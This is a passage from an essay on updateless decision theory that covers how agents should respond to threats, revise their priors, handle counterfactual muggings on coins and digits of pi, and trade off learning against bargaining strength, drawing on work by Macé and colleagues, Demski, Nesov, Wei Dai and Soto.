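Suppose the victim loses 1 by yielding and 10 by being punished, and refuses because it thinks only 5% of potential threateners are unconditional. If the true share is 30%, it loses 300 over 100 encounters instead of the 50 it expected. Yielding every time would have lost 100. The same mistake doesn't harm an updateful victim, because it yields after seeing each threatener's proof and loses 100 whatever it believed about the share.

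The opposite mistake does less harm. A victim that puts the share at 20% when it is really 1% yields every time and loses 1 per encounter, when refusing would have lost 0.1. In this example, wrongly yielding adds at most 1 to the loss per encounter, while wrongly refusing can add up to 9. The 10% threshold already accounts for this difference, but only if the victim's estimate of the share is sound.

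A victim that was unsure what share of potential threateners are unconditional can plan to learn it. Suppose its prior gave a 90% chance that the share is 1% and a 10% chance that it is 41%, which averages 5%. If the victim expects many encounters and can tell how many potential threateners it has met, it should refuse at first, keep count, and start yielding if about four in ten of them threaten it. Responsive threateners could inflate the count only by making threats they know the victim will refuse. A victim that was certain the share was 5% keeps refusing however many threats it receives. A victim also can't plan for a kind of threatener it has never thought of.

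### What counts as a reason to revise the prior?

A rule that let the victim revise its prior whenever refusing looked harmful would amount to updating on the threat. Macé and colleagues discuss two other reasons for revision. The agent might conceive of a possibility that its prior did not contain (awareness growth), or it might find better principles for assigning probabilities. In both cases, the agent replaces its old prior with the one it now thinks it should have had.

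A rough test is whether the same thought could have changed the victim's prior before any threat arrived. The thought that some people punish refusals as a religious duty passes, but the thought that this threatener will punish a refusal fails, because the prior already allowed for meeting such a person.

The test doesn't determine how much probability to give a new possibility. Under a popular rule called reverse Bayesianism, the agent should keep the ratios between the probabilities of its old possibilities the same. If a victim thought threateners were equally likely to be rivals or strangers, and now gives 20% to religious sects, it should give 40% to each of the others. But the rule would also allow 1% or 90% for the sects, and whether the victim should refuse depends on that number. Macé and colleagues also report critics' objection that the rule can't hold in general, because a new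 possibility may also be a reason to change the old ratios.

### Alice meets a predictor she had not imagined

Macé and colleagues apply these ideas to their game of Chicken, in which Alice moves second and loses 10 in a crash or 1 by swerving. When she knew from the start about "crazy" predictors, which dare whatever her policy is, she only had to compare their prior probability with one in ten. Now suppose such a predictor has never occurred to her. She is sure that if her policy is always to dare, the predictor will foresee this and swerve, but then she sees it dare.

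In her own model of the game, this can't happen. Macé and colleagues assume that the surprise makes her think of the crazy type, though they note that she might instead doubt her senses. Her policy must now cover three situations. In the first, she sees the predictor swerve. In the second, she sees it dare while knowing only of normal predictors, which is how she imagined a dare beforehand. In the third, she sees it dare and knows of both types, which is what actually happens when it dares. A normal predictor foresees what she would do in all three.

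A closed-minded Alice ignores the new idea and dares as planned, so she crashes if the predictor is crazy. Ignoring new ideas keeps her consistent over time, but Macé and colleagues consider it clearly undesirable when the prior left out something important. It also isn't always possible, because if Alice had discovered a rule that forbids daring, her old plan would no longer tell her what to do.

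Their preferred alternative is called ex-ante optimal open-minded updatelessness. Alice works out what prior she should have had at the outset, given everything she can now conceive of. She then follows the policy that would have been best by that prior, choosing only among policies that fit what she has already done. For example, a principle of indifference would give each type of predictor a probability of one half. Macé and colleagues call this unrealistic and suggest that she might think about how evolution or similar processes shape the opponents she could meet. Her losses are:

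| | Alice dares anyway | Alice swerves |
|---|---|---|
| Against a normal predictor | 0 | 1 |
| Against a crazy predictor | 10 | 1 |
| On average, if half are crazy | 5 | 1 |
| On average, if 5% are crazy | 0.5 | 1 |

Alice swerves if her revised prior that the predictor is crazy is one half. If it is 5%, she dares, as a closed-minded Alice would, and crashes if the predictor is crazy. So even an open-minded agent can refuse to give way to someone who is certain not to give way. Seeing the predictor dare gave Alice the idea that a predictor could be crazy, but she does not treat what she saw as evidence that this one is.

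### Why Alice can't have both optimality and protection

Suppose Alice's revised prior is one half. A normal predictor can foresee that if it dares, she will think of crazy predictors, revise her prior and swerve. It therefore dares, and she loses 1. A closed-minded Alice would have lost nothing against the same predictor, because it would have foreseen that she would dare, and it would have swerved.

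Macé and colleagues call an agent exploitable if an adversary does best by making it aware of something, and the agent then does worse against that adversary than it would have under its old policy. They also describe an open-minded agent that follows its revised prior unless that would make it exploitable, in which case it keeps its old policy. In this game, that agent dares, even though by the revised prior daring loses 5 on average and swerving loses only 1.

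Once the predictor has dared, Alice can only dare or swerve. If she would swerve, a normal predictor can exploit her. Daring avoids this, but if her revised prior says that more than one in ten predictors are crazy, daring is not the best policy by that prior, so neither choice meets both requirements. If the proportion is below one in ten, daring meets both.

Yielding at random can narrow the conflict. In the earlier threat example, a victim that yields just under half the time deters responsive threateners. If its revised prior is that 15% of threateners are unconditional, it loses about 0.83 on average, compared with 1 for always yielding and 1.5 for always refusing. The best of the three policies is then one that responsive threateners can't exploit. If the revised prior is one half, however, the mixed policy loses about 2.75, so the victim should always yield and the conflict remains.

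Macé and colleagues prefer the optimal version because they think the other version puts too much weight on avoiding exploitation. An Alice who had always known about crazy predictors, and thought half of all predictors were crazy, would also have swerved, and a normal predictor would have taken the same advantage of her. Being open-minded therefore leaves Alice no worse off than if she had been fully aware from the start.

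The predictor's one new power is to influence what Alice thinks of. A threatener might tell a victim about sects that punish every refusal without mentioning that other victims have begun refusing together. The victim would then revise its prior using only the ideas that favour yielding. Before acting on a new idea, an open-minded victim should look for ideas the threatener had reason to leave out.

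Macé and colleagues think Alice might also prefer to become closed-minded if constantly revising her prior took too much computation, or if she feared that revising it would lead her to beliefs or preferences she now rejects. She could also want this if others responded differently to closed-minded agents, for example because a fixed policy may be easier to simulate and so a more effective commitment. In a commitment race, that gives her a reason to close her mind before she has thought of much. Macé and colleagues worry that early advanced AI systems might do this before they have even conceived of their counterparts' ideas of fairness.

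### Paying every week for the same toss

Awareness growth doesn't help an agent whose prior already included everything relevant but gave some of it the wrong weight. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) argues that such an agent may also need to move away from its first prior. The argument begins with a counterfactual mugging that never ends. Omega tosses a coin once, gets tails, and asks the agent for $100. A week later it asks for another $100 because of the same toss, and says it will keep coming back every week forever. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000 in every week for which it predicted the agent would have paid after tails.

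Each payment is as good a bargain as the first under the original prior, so an updateless agent never stops paying. After 100 weeks, it has given away $10,000 because of a chance at $1 million that it has known for nearly two years was lost. Demski expects many people who would pay once to feel foolish by then. But some readers were happy to keep paying, and one commenter compared the problem to a single mugging with a recurring charge. The agent learns nothing new about the coin in those 100 weeks. Demski later admitted that the example only persuades people who already share his intuition.

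He considers another of his examples more persuasive. Suppose the agent's prior gave a 50% chance of being in Lizard World, whose inhabitants richly reward anyone whose policy is to act on updated probabilities. The agent finds itself on Earth instead. If the lizards' reward was large enough, the agent will refuse to pay Omega on Earth, even though it knows there are no lizards there. No-mega, who rewards agents that would have refused Omega, creates the same problem. Demski argues that a realistic agent can't just leave such worlds out of its prior, because it needs a broad prior to find out what world it is in, and a broad prior contains many strange worlds.

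These worlds could also distort a policy on threats. In the earlier example, the victim did best by yielding only to members of a sect who bore a brand that nobody could copy. Refusing them too would have lost it another 0.45 on average. Now suppose the victim's prior includes a 1% chance of a world where someone gives it 100 for being the kind of victim that refuses even the sect. That is worth 1 on average, which outweighs the loss, so the victim refuses the sect too. It keeps doing so even after learning that it isn't in that world.

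One critic replied that ordinary Bayesian agents have a similar problem. For example, an agent might avoid apples all its life because it thinks a god will reward it after death. Demski agreed but thought the updateless problem was harder to solve, because an updateful agent can at least stop caring about a world once it learns that it isn't in that world. Another critic suggested that worlds that reward a policy might cancel out worlds that punish it. Demski accepted that he had overstated the problem but doubted that everything would cancel.

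### Learning with a delay

One solution Demski considers is to let the agent update, but only after a delay. In simplified form, his condition of "Eventual Learning" says:

At time *t*, follow the policy that is best by P(*f*(*t*))

Here P(*n*) is the prior updated on everything observed up to time *n*, and *f*(*t*) grows without limit as *t* does. If *f*(*t*) is always one year before *t*, the agent judges today's problem by the probabilities it held a year ago. It keeps paying Omega for a year after learning how the coin landed, then stops.

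A victim who waits one year before taking a threat into account would still refuse a blackmailer whose program will publish her secret within 24 hours. But if a threatener gives her two years to pay, she will take the threat into account after one year and yield. A responsive threatener can foresee this and set a long deadline, so the delay protects only against threats that expire before it ends.

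Demski uses Eventual Learning to show that updateless decision theory can prevent an agent from learning what problem it faces, although the theory's usual successes depend on the agent having learned this. He doesn't claim that rationality requires Eventual Learning. An imaginary opponent in his essay objects that an updateless agent gives something up in its actual situation only when it has a good reason, and that updating would discard that reason. Demski replies that a reason according to the prior is only a good reason if the prior is good. We usually assume the prior is good when we describe a problem and stipulate that the coin is fair.

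Demski's opponent insists that an agent has to trust its own prior. Demski asks him to imagine programming an AI to use the human prior when nobody knows which of two candidates is the right one. The opponent agrees that the AI should find out, since averaging the two could be disastrous. Demski argues that people are in the same position, because they are still working out which prior they should endorse. One of Demski's readers thought this was a philosophical problem that had little to do with learning. If so, working out which prior to endorse is closer to revising principles, which Macé and colleagues allow, than to following a rule that updates on everything after a delay.

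### Letting hypotheses bargain

Demski made a more concrete proposal in *Geometric UDT* (2025). He divides the prior into hypotheses and treats them as parties to a negotiation. If they can't agree, the agent follows the policy that an updateful agent would follow. Otherwise, it uses the Nash bargaining solution and chooses the policy that maximises:

the product, over all hypotheses, of (expected utility of the policy − expected utility of the updateful policy)

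Both expected utilities are conditional on the hypothesis in question being true. Under each hypothesis, the agent's policy must do at least as well in expectation as the updateful policy, so the agent can't have completely ignored a hypothesis that turns out to be true.

Demski's example is an AI that has to learn whether people value puppies or rainbows, starting with even odds. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. The AI can easily find out which they value. Making what they value is worth 95 on average, compared with 50 for always making rainbows, so an updateless AI does what people want.

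The result changes if people also care about what the AI would have made had their values been different. Demski calls such values "nosy neighbors". If people value puppies, each possible universe full of puppies is now worth 90, including the one in which people would have valued rainbows. Likewise, if people value rainbows, each universe full of rainbows is worth 100. Always making rainbows is then worth 100 on average, while making what people turn out to value is still worth 95, so an updateless AI makes rainbows even after learning that people love puppies. Geometric UDT rejects the change to always making rainbows because the puppy hypothesis would get 0 from it, compared with 90 from the updateful policy.

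One critic thought it was correct to always make rainbows if people really had such values, since rainbows are easier to make. Demski answered that this is right if the even odds are part of what people want, but not if the odds come from ignorance about what people value.

When applied to threats, the proposal's result depends on how the victim divides its prior into hypotheses. Suppose this threatener is unconditional under one hypothesis and responsive under the other. The updateful policy is to yield, which loses 1 under both. Refusing would lose 10 under the first hypothesis, so the proposal rules it out and the victim yields.

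Suppose the victim has two hypotheses about the share of threateners who are unconditional. If the shares are 1% and 9%, refusing loses 0.1 or 0.9 on average. Both are better than losing 1 by giving in, so the victim refuses. If the shares are 1% and 41%, refusing loses 4.1 under the second hypothesis, which blocks a policy of always refusing even if the victim thinks that hypothesis unlikely. This rule would protect a victim against some badly mistaken priors, but it may give up deterrence whenever the victim takes seriously a hypothesis under which refusing loses more than giving in. Demski suggests also weighting the hypotheses by their probability. That makes the result depend less on how the agent divides its prior, but a hypothesis could still block a policy that did worse under it.

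Demski also points out that two hypotheses might be exactly opposed, so that any policy that does better under one does worse under the other. The product is then zero at best, and the agent has no reason to adopt even a change that would do better under every other hypothesis. With a very broad prior, every hypothesis might have an opposite. He suggests that it might be enough for a change to benefit a sufficiently large coalition of hypotheses, but he doesn't say how to choose the coalition.

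### A mugging on a mathematical fact

So far, the agent has learned by observing, but it can also learn by thinking. Nesov devised a version of the counterfactual mugging in which Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin. The 10,000th decimal digit is 8, which is even, so Omega asks the agent for $100. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given the agent $10,000 if it predicted that the agent would pay when the digit was even.

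An agent that hasn't calculated the digit may treat it like a fair coin. Under that prior, paying is worth $4,950 on average, as before. But when Omega asks for the money, the agent can calculate the digit and prove it could never have been odd. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too* compares the request to a demand for payment because 2 + 2 = 4. To stay consistent with its earlier plan, the agent seems to need a fixed "logical prior" that keeps giving weight to mathematical claims it has since disproved.

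It isn't obvious what Omega is predicting. If it runs an unaltered copy of the agent that can calculate the digit, the agent could adopt the rule of paying only if the digit is odd. It would then get the reward when the digit is odd, because the copy would pay, and it would refuse and keep its $100 when the digit is even. Nesov rules this out by having Omega alter the copy so that its calculation gives the opposite result. One commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too* argued that without an alteration like this the problem isn't well defined, because nobody can correctly verify that an odd digit is even.

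An agent also has to decide how much of what it knows, or could learn, to ignore. *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* considers two parties who want to combine their goals in one AI. They could decide now how much weight each goal gets, or let the AI decide once it has worked out what each side could achieve. They could also bargain as if they knew less than they do. A party that stands to lose from a fact would like the other to ignore it, so the two may disagree about which facts to ignore.

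### When more computing power hurts

Working out what another agent will do can be as harmful as seeing what it has done. Gary Drescher's example, known as "agent simulates predictor", is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has far more computing power than the predictor. The agent uses this power to work out the prediction, and so learns whether the opaque box is full. Taking both boxes gives it an extra $1,000 either way, so it takes both. The predictor can foresee this by general reasoning, without copying the agent's whole calculation, and leaves the box empty.

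*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* describes two formal versions. The one that fails is similar to a model by Vladimir Slepnev. In both, the agent and the predictor each search for mathematical proofs about what the other will do. Their axioms differ, and one set is strong enough to prove that the other is reliable. In one version, the agent has the stronger axioms but can only search for proofs up to a certain length. It can prove that the predictor will fill the box if and only if the agent takes one box, so it takes one box and gets $1 million.

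In the other version, the agent and the predictor swap methods. The agent now has the weaker axioms but can search long enough to trace everything the predictor does. It can prove whether the predictor fills the box and, in either case, that taking both boxes yields $1,000 more. It takes both, the predictor proves that it will, and the agent gets only $1,000. A commenter pointed out that this agent can't prove from its axioms that the predictor's axioms are consistent, so it may have no good reason to trust the predictor. That may excuse its choice, but it still ends up with less money.

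In *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*, Wei Dai describes a similar problem in a prisoner's dilemma between two updateless agents. One agent has much longer to think, so while working out the consequences of its options, it is likely to simulate the other and prove what the other will do. It then defects. In 2011, he proposed that agents should choose how long to think as well as what to do. Each could turn itself into a program that cooperates only if the other does the same within a time limit. He later said he wasn't very happy with the idea.

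Threats can create the same difficulty. Suppose a victim's prior includes the threatener's program. Whether the threatener will punish a refusal is then a mathematical fact, which the victim can work out without seeing a contract. If the victim calculates that the threatener will punish and treats that as settled, it yields, because yielding loses 1 and refusing loses 10. A threatener that can foresee this will bind itself to punish. A victim with less computing power might never finish the calculation, so the threatener would have less reason to threaten it.

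### Is there a trade-off between learning and bargaining strength?

Martín Soto, who had worked with Demski on these problems, argued in 2024 that the difficulty is unavoidable. The more an agent lets its actions depend on what it learns, the better it can respond to its circumstances, including ones it never foresaw. But others can then influence its actions by influencing what it learns. The agent faces this tradeoff separately for every piece of information, including every digit of pi, and no known decision theory gives a general rule for which pieces it should act on.

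Soto thinks an agent can't solve the problem by learning everything first and then deciding what to use. If that decision depends on the information, a threatener can still influence it, and if it doesn't, the agent is deciding by its prior and remains updateless. Worry about being influenced by information can also contribute to a commitment race. In Chicken, a driver may commit to daring before even thinking about the other's likely move, for fear of discovering a reason to swerve.

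Yudkowsky replied that learning something shouldn't harm updateless agents, because they can respond to whatever they learn as their past selves would have wanted. The exception is when someone punishes them just for knowing something, and he added that anyone who did this would have to end up worse off.

Soto agreed and said that his talk of agents being "scared" to learn was something of a caricature. His problem was about which information an agent should let affect its actions. The agent has to use its prior to decide this before it knows what the information will show, and no rule gives good results for every prior. Agents with different priors may therefore choose policies that clash, as the threatener and the victim did earlier.

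Soto's main claim survives the exchange, because a victim who can read a contract safely must still decide whether to act on it. But the trade-off may be more severe in some cases than in others. Soto accepts that some information may be safe for almost any agent to use, and that agents may learn to recognise it. He doubts that greater intelligence alone would be enough. Better reasoning helps a Go player beat a human, but not an equally improved copy of itself, and he thinks bargaining may be more like playing against the copy. He thought it unlikely that most superintelligent AI systems would settle on the same degree of updatelessness.

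### Updating on calculations but not on observations

One commenter on Soto's argument proposed that an agent should update on what it calculates but stay updateless about what it observes. It would then pay Omega after an ordinary coin toss, and could still refuse a threat backed by a newly signed contract. But it would never have a reason to avoid thinking clearly, so agents in commitment races might no longer gain by committing before they think. A comment on Demski's essay similarly suggests relying on the prior about physics but learning about logic.

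The proposal has drawbacks, which its supporter accepted. An agent that follows it keeps its $100 when Omega uses a digit of pi, and loses to predictors that it can simulate. The agent also gives in to a threatener if it can work out from its prior alone that the threatener will punish a refusal. So a threatener might prefer to use a simple, well-known program that victims can analyse in advance, rather than send them a contract.

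The supporter doubted that such cases would be common, and said that an agent that expected one could bind itself beforehand or build another agent to handle it. Soto answered that the agent would have to choose that commitment before it had thought much, and so might choose badly. He also questioned whether there is a sharp line between calculation and observation, and whether other agents would respect it. As long as some other agents can gain by ignoring what they calculate, an agent that always acts on its own calculations will sometimes give in to those agents.
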